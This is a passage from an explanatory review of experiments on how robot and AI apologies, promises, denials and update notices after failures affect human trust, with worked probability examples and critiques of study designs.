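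The hospital experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* gives more detail, although it analysed only 16 people. In each of 60 trials, participants chose either to send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by hand. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, a denial, or an apology with a promise.

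The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each person has either high or low trust at any moment. They used it to infer each person's level of trust from their choices, and to estimate how likely each event was to move a person from one level to the other.

| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 100% |
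| Failure, then apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure, then denial | 0% | 88% |

The apology and promise had a slight chance of restoring low trust and did worst at preserving high trust. A single successful delivery was about five times as likely to restore trust. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the apology and promise always accompanied bad news. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot failed and said nothing, so it can't separate the damage done by the failure from any benefit of what the robot said next.

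The study's design gave the promise little chance to work. Each trial used a robot with a different name, so that participants would not hear several styles of message from the same robot. The robot that said "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" was therefore not the one that offered to make the next delivery. Participants had no particular reason to apply one robot's promise to another, unless they took it as a promise on behalf of the whole fleet.

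Restoring trust would not have helped these participants. They gained 50 points for a successful robot delivery, lost 100 for a failed one, and gained 30 for delivering by hand. With a 75 per cent success rate, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, compared with 30 by hand. The robot would have been the better choice only with a success rate above about 87 per cent. A wary participant persuaded by a promise to send the robot again would have earned, on average, 17.5 fewer points per delivery.

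This problem is easy to miss because researchers usually count a return of trust as a success, even though it helps the user only if the robot deserves that trust.

### What the pooled results add

Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis combined many small experiments with conflicting results. Hindi reports that repair had a statistically significant effect on trust, but Esterwood describes it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Apologies and explanations were the most effective types of message, ahead of promises. Schweitzer and colleagues found the reverse for people. In their trust game, a promise worked well and an apology barely worked.

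One possible reason is that a partner in a trust game can decide to return the money, while a robot can't decide to read serial numbers correctly. An explanation at least gives the user some information about the cause of the error. The difference may also come from combining dissimilar experiments. In the evacuation experiment, changing the timing and one word of the promise raised the share of people following the robot from 40 to 79 per cent, and an average of the two results would describe neither promise well. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reports a similar problem across the whole field, with no clear pattern in the results and no system in how researchers vary their experiments.

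An effect as small as the pooled one takes a large sample to detect. By a common convention, a small effect is a difference between groups of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). A researcher needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the vehicle experiment had only 10 per group. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is very large, about 0.94 standard deviations or more. The 1.37-point gain in benevolence may be real, but a larger experiment would probably find a smaller gain.

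## What happens to trust when the machine promises and then fails again?

Nesset and colleagues tested this directly in an online study of a robot that failed more than once. The failure was incongruence, a mismatch between a robot's words and its body language, as when a robot says "left" and points right. After failing, the robot gave either a general apology or one with something added, such as a warning or a promise.

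The mismatches lowered trust overall. Making a promise and then breaking it also significantly lowered trust compared with the general apology. Since the promise was added to an apology, the difference probably comes from the broken promise. But the comparison cannot show whether people trust a robot that breaks a promise less than one that says nothing, because the apology itself may have helped.

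Incongruence, such as saying one thing and pointing to another, is an unusual failure to combine with a promise. Either the speech or the gesture is wrong, so listeners have some reason to doubt the robot's words before it promises anything. They may also take the mismatch as a sign of deceit. Sebo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot seemed less trustworthy when it used the same nonverbal signals that make people seem untrustworthy. A broken promise might do less harm to trust in the warehouse robot, because picking the wrong box with a faulty gripper doesn't involve its speech.

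Nesset's doctoral thesis, *Building and breaking trust* (2025), describes two studies of repeated failures in which both a robot and a human actor gave mixed signals. Including a human actor helps to separate people's general dislike of mixed signals from their reaction to a machine that gives them.

### A bigger drop or a lower end point

The broken-promise result could mean only that trust falls from a higher point after a promise than after an apology, or it could mean that trust also ends up lower. Suppose trust is at 5 out of 7 after an apology and falls to 4 at the next failure. If trust is at 6 after a promise and also falls to 4, a designer might accept the bigger drop, since the promise raised trust for a while and left it no lower in the end. If trust falls from 6 to 3, the designer would have done better to leave the promise out.

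The abstract by Nesset and colleagues fits either pattern. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots can detect and repair their failures, says the research shows that trust "drops more sharply" after a broken promise, which suggests the bigger drop.

A bigger drop is what we should expect even from someone who feels no resentment and simply updates on the robot's performance. Suppose a robot that has really improved succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and one that hasn't succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A user who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot has improved expects it to succeed at a rate of

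0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67.

The robot now promises to do better. The user takes this as evidence and raises the chance of improvement to 60 per cent, so expected reliability rises to

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81.

Then the robot fails. An improved robot fails 5 per cent of the time and an unimproved one 40 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the robot has improved:

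(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.03 / 0.19 ≈ 0.16.

The table compares this user with one who heard no promise.

| | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of improvement before the failure | 20% | 60% |
| Expected reliability before the failure | 67% | 81% |
| Chance of improvement after one failure | 3% | 16% |
| Expected reliability after one failure | 61% | 66% |
| Drop in expected reliability | 6 points | 15 points |
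| Expected reliability after two failures | 60% | 61% |

The promise makes the drop in confidence about two and a half times as large, but the user who heard it still ends up slightly more confident in the robot. Changing the numbers would not reverse this order. A failure is eight times as likely from an unimproved robot as from an improved one, so each failure divides the odds of improvement by eight, whatever the user believed beforehand. If both users judge the robot only by its performance, the one who heard the promise starts with higher odds and still has higher odds after any number of failures, though more failures narrow the gap in their confidence.

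Trust ends up lower only if the user learns something from the broken promise that the failure alone would not have shown. Deciding that the promise carried no information is not enough. A user who decides this goes back to a 20 per cent chance of improvement, takes the failure into account, and arrives at 61 per cent, the same as the other user. Ignoring the promise cancels its benefit without creating a penalty. A penalty could appear later, if the robot's next message has no effect while the next message from a robot that has only apologised still helps.

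A penalty could appear at once if the user treats the broken promise as evidence about the robot's performance. Suppose the user also suspects that some badly made robots, which succeed only 30 per cent of the time, promise to improve regardless of the facts. After hearing a promise, the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the robot has improved, a 20 per cent chance that it is an ordinary unimproved robot, and a 20 per cent chance that it is one of the badly made ones. Expected reliability is then 75 per cent, still higher than for the silent robot. After one failure it falls to 47 per cent, below the silent robot's 61 per cent.

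Trust can also fall when people expect the robot to be just as reliable as before. Someone who considers it a liar may refuse to depend on it, even if they think it will probably get the next box right.

### Three errors in the warehouse

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three errors and followed each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After the third error, no message had fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness. Esterwood later wrote, in summarising the results, that this held for both perceived ability and perceived integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials did worst.

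People who heard three promises did not rate the robot noticeably lower than people who heard three apologies. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that broken promises are especially damaging, though it comes from a mild kind of failure.

Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, at the end of the experiment, so they can't show that people give a robot two chances and stop trusting it after the third error, as their title suggests. The promise may have worked after the first error and failed after the second, or it may never have worked. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes apologies, explanations and promises as becoming less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate, but showing a decline requires more than one measurement. *When Robots Say No* suggests instead that the repair was incomplete because the robot made its next error before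 trust had time to recover.

In *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information press release about the experiment, Esterwood says robots should master a new task before they try to repair trust, because otherwise they may lose it for good. Robert adds that workers who have given up on a robot may find ways to work around it. They would then have no chance to notice if it improved. The experiments did not test this, because participants in the warehouse had to keep checking the robot's boxes.

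#### Trust before and after each error

Esterwood and Robert's 2022 experiment, with 100 people, tracked trust from one error to the next. The results show how much trust people lost after each error when the robot stayed silent, compared with a robot that made no errors. They also show whether the loss of trust differed among the five groups (one for each of four messages and one for silence).

| Error | Extra trust lost by the silent robot, compared with an error-free robot | Difference between the five groups |
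|---|---|---|
| First (box 3) | 1.08 points | p = 0.063 |
| Second (box 6) | 0.93 points | p = 0.30 |
| Third (box 9) | 1.00 points | p = 0.77 |

Each error lowered trust by about a point, and what the robot said made no significant difference overall after any of them. The closest result to an effect came after the first error, before the robot could have broken a promise.

With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate penalty for broken promises. Participants also filled out the questionnaire after the new promise, so any benefit from that promise could have offset the harm from breaking the old one. A rating taken between the error and the new promise would separate the two effects.

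The messages' effects varied from one error to the next (p = 0.01). After the second error, the promise worked better for people who liked the idea of working with robots than for people who didn't, and this difference was the significant result. Esterwood later summarized it as repairs significantly affecting trust only after the second violation, which makes it sound as if the messages worked in general at that point.

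In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) ran a larger version with 400 people, divided equally between a robot that promised, one that apologised, one that denied its errors, one that stayed silent and one that made no errors. Their statistical model of the changes in trust did not fit significantly better when the effect of each message was allowed to differ between the first, second and third errors (p = 0.29). They therefore found no sign that a promise works differently once the robot has already made the same promise and failed again.

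The drop in trust was also slightly smaller at the second error than at the first, by 0.14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The drop at the third error did not differ significantly from the first. People do not seem to have grown angrier with each broken promise. They may have come to expect the robot to get some boxes wrong, so they learned less from another mistake.

In this experiment, Esterwood and Robert removed and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, more than 40 per cent of everyone who took part. The people who remained were at least reading the questions, but they may have been more careful than ordinary users.

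#### Was the promise really broken?

The warehouse robot gets two boxes right before its next error, so it breaks its promise about "next time" only if participants took that to mean "from now on". The two correct boxes also give the user some evidence of improvement, which softens the effect of the error. In the worked example, two correct picks before the failure would leave the user who heard the promise expecting 71 per cent reliability instead of 66.

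The errors also did participants little harm. In the experiment with 400 people, participants earned a point for catching a wrong box, just as they did for approving a correct one, and the session took 15 to 25 minutes. Someone who relies on a delivery robot's promise to bring their medicine has more to lose. They also have days, rather than seconds, to think about the promise before the robot breaks it.

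These features probably explain some of the difference between the warehouse results and those of Nesset and colleagues. The two sets of experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they use different failures and comparisons.

### When a mistake looks like a lie

The promise in Sebo and colleagues' spaceship game is much harder to interpret charitably. Before freezing the participant's ship, the robot, Echo, says that not freezing each other would be in both players' interests, and adds, "I promise I won't immobilize you." The 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, played against Echo in person for ten one-minute rounds.

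Echo first blamed the wrong button or cheered, then either apologised or denied having pressed the button at all. The table shows how often participants used their first power-up to freeze Echo in return, how much they trusted it after the game, and how strongly they agreed that "Echo lied to me". The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's other averages and group sizes.

| What Echo said | Participants who froze Echo at the first chance | Trust (1–7) | Agreement that Echo lied (1–7) |
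|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Pleased, then apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Pleased, then denial | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

When the robot, Echo, apologised and blamed pressing the wrong button, people rated their agreement that it had lied at 5.05 out of 7 on average, a point above the middle of the scale, even though breaking a sincere promise by mistake isn't lying. The average across all four groups was 5.56. People who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied also trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.56.

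This suggests how a competence failure can look like an integrity failure. If Echo had promised nothing and then pressed the wrong button, it would have seemed clumsy. After a promise, the same mistake also makes Echo's earlier statement false, and the participant has to explain that too. Echo might have been dishonest, sincere but mistaken about its abilities, or careless in promising without considering whether it could deliver.

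How people explain a robot's failure affects how hard it is to regain their trust. Sebo and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people weigh good and bad evidence differently when they judge skill than when they judge honesty. A cook who burns one dinner may still be a good cook, and an excellent meal the next day does a lot to prove it. But people see a cashier who steals once as a thief, and a month of honest shifts does little to change their minds. If a broken promise makes people see a robot's mistake as a matter of honesty rather than skill, each later success will do less to restore trust.

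This shift is probably weaker for most machines than it was for Echo. Echo was the participant's opponent and stood to gain from freezing their ship, so "I hit the wrong button" was a convenient excuse. It had also promised not to do something, and a player can normally keep such a promise by not pressing a button. The warehouse robot gains nothing from picking the wrong box, so people have little reason to suspect it of doing so on purpose.

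The experiment also had no group in which Echo froze the participant's ship without having promised anything. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people thought Echo had lied because it broke its promise, which is likely, but the experiment can't confirm this without that comparison. In the groups where Echo denied pressing the button, participants may also have been responding to that separate lie. The most informative group is therefore the one in which Echo apologized for pressing the wrong button. Its answers varied a lot (the standard deviation was 1.94), and many people in it evidently accepted that Echo had made a mistake.

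Participants' anger also faded quickly. At the first opportunity, 45 per cent of people whose robot had seemed pleased froze it, compared with 21 per cent of those whose robot had blamed the wrong button. The two groups did not differ significantly at either of the next two opportunities. Participants rated their trust after the game, so the ratings also reflect seven more rounds, including one in which Echo had another power-up and left them alone.

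Twenty participants reported that they had promised Echo in return not to freeze it, and 18 of them never did, even though Echo had already broken its own promise. Of the other 62 participants, 32 never froze it. The people who had made a promise also trusted Echo more after the game. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been trusting people to begin with, which would explain both results even if the promise caused neither.

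### Low integrity ratings can mislead

In the warehouse experiments, Esterwood and Robert found that no message fully restored the robot's perceived integrity after three errors. This was true even of robots that had only apologised or explained, without promising anything. Integrity covers consistency as well as honesty, so a robot can get a low rating just for repeatedly picking the wrong box. A low integrity rating after a broken promise is therefore weak evidence that people think the robot lied. Sebo and colleagues' measure is more useful here because they asked about lying directly.

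People may not distinguish an AI's mistakes from deception very well, even when asked directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants, some of them consistently unhelpful, tried to persuade participants of an answer. The researchers asked whether the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and whether someone had deliberately instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Participants rated the two possibilities very similarly. Confident bad advice looks the same to a user whatever its cause, and a broken promise may pose the same problem.

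### Which explanation the evidence supports

Most of the warehouse results can be explained by participants adjusting their trust to the robot's performance, without forming an opinion about its honesty. Each error lowered trust, the promise group did about as well as the apology group, and repeating a promise did not make it noticeably less effective.

The best evidence that people stop believing the speaker comes from the human trust game, where a new promise had almost no effect after two broken ones. People probably sometimes reason the same way about machines, but the warehouse results suggest that a few harmless errors are not enough to make them do so.

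Echo's participants went further and tended to believe it was a liar. The difference between Echo and the warehouse robot matches the difference between promising an act and promising a skill. If people think a machine could have kept its promise just by choosing to, they have reason to doubt its honesty when it doesn't. If they think it tried and failed, they mainly learn that it isn't very good at the task, and perhaps that it judges its own abilities poorly.

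Nesset and colleagues' result could fit any of these explanations. If trust fell further after the broken promise but from a higher starting point, the robot's performance alone explains the drop. If trust ended up lower than after a general apology, participants must have judged the robot on something besides its performance. This second possibility is more plausible here than for the warehouse robot, because this robot's mixed signals had already made its communication suspect.

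An experiment could settle this question by giving some people a promise, others an apology and others no message, then having the machine fail in the same way for everyone. Participants would rate their trust after the message, after the failure and again after any new message. They would also estimate how often the machine will succeed. If people who heard the promise gave the same estimate as everyone else but were less willing to depend on the machine, they would have to be objecting to something other than its skill.

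The experiment could also vary whether the promise had any basis. A robot might fail through bad luck after a real repair, or it might promise to improve when nobody has changed anything. *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair* (Albayram, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) examined empty promises in automated systems. A user who sees only the failure can't tell an empty promise from an unlucky one. If trust falls further when the user learns that the promise was empty, the extra fall must come from a judgement about the speaker.

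### Repeated failures without a promise

Newer studies of repeated failure provide a baseline for judging what a broken promise would add. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot helped with two construction tasks, failed once in each, and apologised with a sad face after each failure. In the first task, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In the second task, the apology recovered 38 per cent of the loss, and trust ended at 61.0, slightly below the 65.3 participants reported before working with the robot.

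The apology worked nearly as well the second time, though the tasks were different and the study did not include a robot that stayed silent for comparison. An apology may work better than a promise after a second failure because it makes no claim about what will happen next, so the robot can repeat it without contradicting itself. If the robot's promise lost most of its effect after one failure while its apology kept working, the difference in their effects would grow with each error, even if nobody thought the robot was dishonest.

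People also learn from repeated errors by chatbots, but less than one might expect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 56 per cent of the participants who initially disagreed with it in the first trial, but only 35 per cent by the fourth, as feedback accumulated. For the helpful assistant, the figure rose from 80 to 95 per cent. Yet on a final trial, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61 per cent of those who disagreed with it, significantly more than chance. The researchers think this was because participants were less sure of their own answers then.

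Designers should therefore be cautious about relying on users' distrust to protect them. A user may have seen an assistant fail several times and still follow its advice on a hard question because they have nothing better to go on. If the assistant also promises to get this one right, the user hears that promise when they are least able to check it. As in the evacuation, the promise may influence what people do without repairing much trust.

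Chatbots can sometimes repair an error on the spot, which is rarely possible for a robot that has dropped a package. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting false information from a social chatbot. When the chatbot corrected itself, users got accurate information and the chatbot kept its credibility. Corrections from elsewhere also fixed the error but damaged the chatbot's credibility. Some users of the self-correcting chatbot still trusted it slightly less than before the error. But unlike a promise, the correction was useful immediately, and its truth didn't depend on how the chatbot performed later.

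## Why do people believe or doubt a machine that says it will improve?

People are more willing to believe that a machine will improve if they have reason to think it has changed. The best evidence comes from the image-classification experiment by Pareek and colleagues. A promise to do better restored no more trust than silence did, but a notice that the AI now ran on an updated model raised trust above its starting level, even though the AI's accuracy was the same in both cases.

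### A promise and an update notice compared

Three hundred people took part, half classifying shapes and half classifying animals. Some animals were familiar, such as cats and horses, and others were obscure, such as the markhor (a wild goat) and the perentie (a large lizard). Each participant looked at a picture, waited three seconds for the AI to name it, and said whether they thought the AI was right. They got no feedback, so they could catch the AI's mistakes only on things they already recognised.

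Over three phases of ten pictures each, the AI's accuracy went from 80 per cent to 20 and back to 80. Between the second and third phases, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, gave an update notice or said nothing. A separate group of participants saw each of these five conditions, and each group had 30 people who saw shapes and 30 who saw animals. After every phase, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

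The bad phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The table compares each message with silence, using trust ratings from the end of the third phase. The figures are derived from the differences Pareek and colleagues report between pairs of messages, adjusted for each person's earlier trust in the AI.

| Message | Effect on final trust, shapes | Effect on final trust, animals |
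|---|---|---|
| Update notice | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Trust was higher after the update notice than after the promise, by 0.67 points for shapes and 0.75 for animals, which is about as much as it had fallen during the bad phase. The promise had almost no effect in either task. The two tasks combined give a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way, so a large benefit from the promise is unlikely, although a small one is possible. The apology looks somewhat better than silence, but it was significantly better only than the denial.

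Participants gave their final ratings after they had seen ten more pictures and the AI had kept its promise. The promise may therefore have had an early effect that faded, as in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, and the final ratings would not have captured it.

It is harder to explain why the update notice still made such a difference after everyone had watched the same recovery. The notice may have changed whether people counted the bad phase when judging the AI. Someone who thinks the AI is still the same one has seen it perform at 80, 20 and 80 per cent, an average of 60. Someone who thinks a new model has replaced it can ignore the first twenty pictures and judge the AI on the last ten.

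That would return trust to its starting level but not raise it higher, because the new model did no better than the old one had in the first phase. Perhaps people expect an updated model to be better than the original. The rise above the starting level is also less certain than the differences in the table, because Pareek and colleagues tested for significant differences between the messages, not between each message and trust in the first phase.

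### Willing to improve, and able to

Participants explained their reactions in writing afterwards. Those who believed the promise tended to think the AI wanted to improve and was able to. One said the AI seemed to be learning. Others doubted its sincerity because it was a machine, or pointed out that saying it would do better didn't mean it would. One participant distrusted the AI more after the promise because "I assumed it was doing its best already."

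This last objection applies to most promises about skill. Few people think that an image classifier makes mistakes out of laziness, so when it promises to do better, people have to trust that its results will change without knowing what will change them.

An update notice gives people a reason to expect improvement. Pareek and colleagues suggest that it also implies the errors had a cause, such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data, and that somebody has fixed it. One participant said that after the notice they no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. The researchers also think that people find technical improvements more predictable than promised changes in behaviour. This fits Albayram and colleagues' finding that users rated "I promise to do better" the least believable kind of promise.

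A denial also shifts blame away from the AI, yet it did worst of all, probably because participants had seen the mistakes themselves. The update notice acknowledged that something had been wrong, whereas the denial contradicted what they had just watched, and some of them called it deceptive.

These comments help explain the result, but they are weaker evidence than the ratings. People often come up with reasons for their reactions afterward, and Pareek and colleagues don't say how many participants gave each reason.

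### The update that never happened

The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, so neither the promise nor the update notice reflected any real improvement. The notice was also false, because it described a change that had not taken place. The experiment shows that people find such a notice persuasive, but it can't show that they are right to believe it.

Only the group that received the update notice had the six-second pause before the next phase, which gave the notice an advantage unrelated to its wording. A promise followed by the same pause might have done a little better, and the update notice without it a little worse. Adding those two groups would show how much of the effect came from the pause.

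Participants were also lucky that the AI did become more accurate. Had it stayed at 20 per cent, the notice would have encouraged them to rely on a system that was usually wrong. They would still have had some protection, because they used the AI's answers on familiar shapes to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. After the AI named a familiar shape correctly, the odds that a participant would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high as after a mistake. A participant who accepted half of its answers after a mistake would therefore accept about 62 per cent after a correct answer.

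This protection depends on having familiar cases to check. A doctor can notice an AI mislabelling an obvious fracture, but a patient who asks about an unfamiliar symptom may have nothing to compare the answer with. Pareek and colleagues warn that checking familiar cases can also mislead people if the AI is much better at those than at unfamiliar ones. They scripted the AI in their experiment so that its visible recovery on cats and horses was a fair guide to its performance on perenties.

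People who use commercial chatbots are used to companies replacing one model with another, so they have some reason to find an update notice plausible. But they can't learn from the notice alone whether the new model fixes the error that bothered them, and most users can't check whether the company has changed anything.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

If belief in a promise depends on seeing the machine as willing and able to change, people who think a robot has intentions should find its promises more convincing. The 400-person warehouse experiment, in which a robot picked the wrong box three times, tested this. After a training round and before the main task, participants answered six questions about the robot's intentional agency, meaning its capacity to plan, reason, control itself and learn, and eleven about its capacity for conscious experience, such as emotion and pain.

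Contrary to the prediction about intentions, the researchers found no evidence that the robot's perceived agency affected how well a promise, an apology or a denial worked. Apologies and denials protected trust better among people who believed the robot had conscious experience, but there was no significant relationship between that belief and how well the promise worked.

It makes sense that an apology's effect would depend on whether the listener thinks a robot can feel regret. The result for promises is more surprising, given what participants wrote in Pareek and colleagues' study. The researchers suggest that crediting a robot with intentions also makes people blame it more for its mistakes, which might cancel out any benefit.

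A simpler explanation is that agency and ability are different. The researchers treat intention as a matter of effort, distinct from whether the robot can perform better. A participant might think that the warehouse robot can plan and control itself but still doubt that this will help it read serial numbers. Testing the explanation that Pareek and colleagues' participants gave would require asking participants whether the robot could get better at this particular task.

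### A promise from a humanlike robot

Intentions should matter more when the machine promises something it can choose to do. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested such a promise with 162 students at the University of Pisa. They used Charness and Dufwenberg's die-rolling game, with the same payoffs in euros instead of dollars. Each participant played player A, who decides whether to opt in and depend on the partner.

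The partner was a very lifelike robot called FACE, a computer in a box with lights, or a professional actress. The actress wore FACE's wig and clothes and kept her face still. The researchers told participants that the machines made their own decisions and did not choose at random. All three used the same recorded or scripted sentences, taken from messages people had written in the original game. Half were promises to roll the die, and the others were remarks like "Good luck!"

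No partner's promise had a significant effect on participants as a whole. The researchers then divided participants by how human they had rated their partner. The table's counts of people who opted in are calculated from the reported percentages and group sizes.

| Partner | How human it seemed | Opted in after an ordinary message | Opted in after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | Less | 8 of 12 | 11 of 15 |
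| FACE | More | 11 of 13 | 10 of 10 |
| Actress | Less | 6 of 11 | 3 of 8 |
| Actress | More | 8 of 15 | 12 of 14 |
| Computer | Less | 15 of 21 | 15 of 19 |
| Computer | More | 8 of 10 | 11 of 14 |

Cominelli and colleagues conclude that the robot's promise increased trust, but only among people who saw the robot as very similar to a human. For the robot, this conclusion rests on two of the 23 participants who rated FACE as more human. These two were the only ones to opt out, and both had heard an ordinary message rather than the promise. If the promise made no difference, there would still be a 31 per cent chance that both had heard the ordinary message. One of the paper's tests gives p = 0.097 and another gives p < 0.001, but the lower figure is hard to believe with so few people opting out.

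The evidence for the actress is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.030 on the first of those tests, but participants rated their partners after hearing the message and making their choice. A warm promise may have made the partner seem more human, or people who had decided to trust their partner may have rated it more generously. To test whether seeming human makes a promise more effective, researchers would need to collect the ratings beforehand, as they did in the warehouse experiment.

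Only 60 per cent of participants trusted the human partner, an actress, enough to opt in, compared with 80 per cent for FACE and 77 per cent for the computer. They may have thought a person would be more tempted by the extra €4. The main worry about a promise to act is whether the partner will want to keep it, and a machine with no use for money could seem safer in that respect.

The experiment also involved no earlier failure, so it provides little evidence about whether a humanlike face would help a robot that has just made a mistake.

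### What people already think of robots

A promise contains little evidence, so its effect may depend on what the listener already believed. Before the task in their 100-person warehouse experiment, Esterwood and Robert asked participants questions such as whether they would enjoy working with a robot or be happy to receive work from one. After the second error, the promise worked better for people who liked the idea of working with a robot. For people who didn't, it may have been the least effective message of all.

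The promise's effect depended on attitude more than any other message's did. Its relationship with attitude differed significantly from that of silence (p = 0.049) and denial (p = 0.023), but not from that of the apology or the explanation.

Esterwood and Robert explain this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with what they believe. Someone who likes robots and sees one fail can either think less of robots or excuse the failure. A promise makes the failure easier to excuse because it implies that their good opinion was right and the robot will soon live up to it. But the experiment did not measure discomfort, and a simpler explanation predicts the same pattern. People who like robots may think them more capable of improving, and so find the promise more believable.

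Neither explanation accounts for why attitude significantly influenced the messages' effects only after the second error, and not after the first (p = 0.69) or third (p = 0.98). Esterwood and Robert speculate that people are still deciding how far to trust the robot at the first error, have made up their minds by the second, and are reconsidering by the third. The result for the second error might also be a fluke, because the groups were so small and each error was analyzed separately. It needs replicating before designers use it to decide which users should hear a promise.

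A general tendency to trust was a more consistent predictor, because it was significantly related to how much trust people lost after each of the three errors.

Pareek and colleagues found that a similar tendency, to trust automation, mattered most when people had little else to judge by. It predicted trust in the first phase, before participants knew the AI well, but not in the second, after they had watched it fail. In the third phase it predicted trust again for animals but not for shapes. The researchers suggest this was because participants were less sure of the animals. They judged the AI correctly on 90 per cent of the familiar animals, compared with almost 100 per cent of the familiar shapes, so some of them may have relied on their general opinion of machines.

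### Giving a reason or making an appeal

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, by the psychologists Richard Pak and Ericka Rovira, offers a broader account of why the same kind of message works in one experiment and fails in another. It treats trust repair as an attempt to persuade and uses the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s.

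According to that theory, a message can persuade someone by two routes. On the central route, it persuades by its content, which must be substantial, and the listener must have the time, ability and motivation to think it through. On the peripheral route, a message that has little content, or that the listener is too busy to consider, can still persuade through an emotional appeal or a simple cue. A long explanation of a camera fault would normally need the central route, and "I'm sorry" would take the peripheral one.

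Pak and Rovira predict that trust regained through the central route will last, while trust regained through the peripheral route will fade sooner. Repeating the message should make it more effective on the central route and less effective on the peripheral one. They rate the evacuation robot's promises near the bottom of their scale for information. On their account, the promise to be a better guide "next time" may have worked but worn off before the fire alarm, while the promise about "this time" was still recent when people chose an exit.

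The route also depends on the listener. In Pak and Rovira's example, a self-driving car swerves and apologises without explaining why, but a passenger who sees the pothole it avoided can supply the explanation and be persuaded by it. Similarly, a user who already thinks that AI systems learn from their mistakes may take "I'll do better" to refer to that learning, while another user may hear only a polite phrase. This would help explain why Pareek and colleagues' participants reacted so differently to the same words.

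The model fits the lasting effect of the update notice, which contained more information than the promise did. It fits the results on repetition less well, because a promise with so little information should have become less effective by the third error in the 400-person warehouse experiment, and the researchers found no sign of that.

The model is also flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. If an apology fails, Pak and Rovira can conclude that its effect was too weak or that it faded before anyone measured it. Their ratings of information content are debatable. They rate the explanation in the 2021 warehouse experiment as high in information, although it did little more than restate the error. They acknowledge that their reading of past experiments is highly speculative. A proper test would vary the amount of information in a promise and measure trust both immediately and after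 a delay.

Even if the model is right, a message can persuade through its content and still be false. People who thought carefully about the update notice would have been more likely to see that it gave a reason for improvement, but they couldn't have worked out just by thinking that the reason was invented.

### Watching a machine learn

Many people doubt that machines learn from experience. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) noted that researchers have long cited this doubt as one possible cause of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better. Their participants thought that algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, but much worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who holds that view has good reason to dismiss a machine's promise to do better.

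Letting people see the improvement can change this view. In an experiment reported in *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. Participants made eight practice estimates and then a ninth that determined their bonus. They had help from an adviser, described as either an industry expert or prediction software.

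Some participants saw the adviser's estimates and the correct answers throughout the practice rounds. For half of them, the adviser's error fell steadily from 12.0 per cent in the first round to 4.5 per cent in the eighth. For the others, the error went up and down without a trend and also finished at 4.5 per cent. A third group practised alone and met the adviser only in the ninth round.

The researchers then measured how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate in the paid round:

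weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

A manager who first guesses 5,000 calls, hears an estimate of 6,000 and settles on 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40 per cent.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight given to human expert | Weight given to software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
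| Errors with improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People were quite willing to follow the software at first. Its influence fell by almost half when they saw it make errors without improving, but software that visibly improved kept most of its influence. The 24-point difference between the two was statistically significant, even though the improving software had a higher average error over the eight rounds (6.3 per cent, compared with 5.5).

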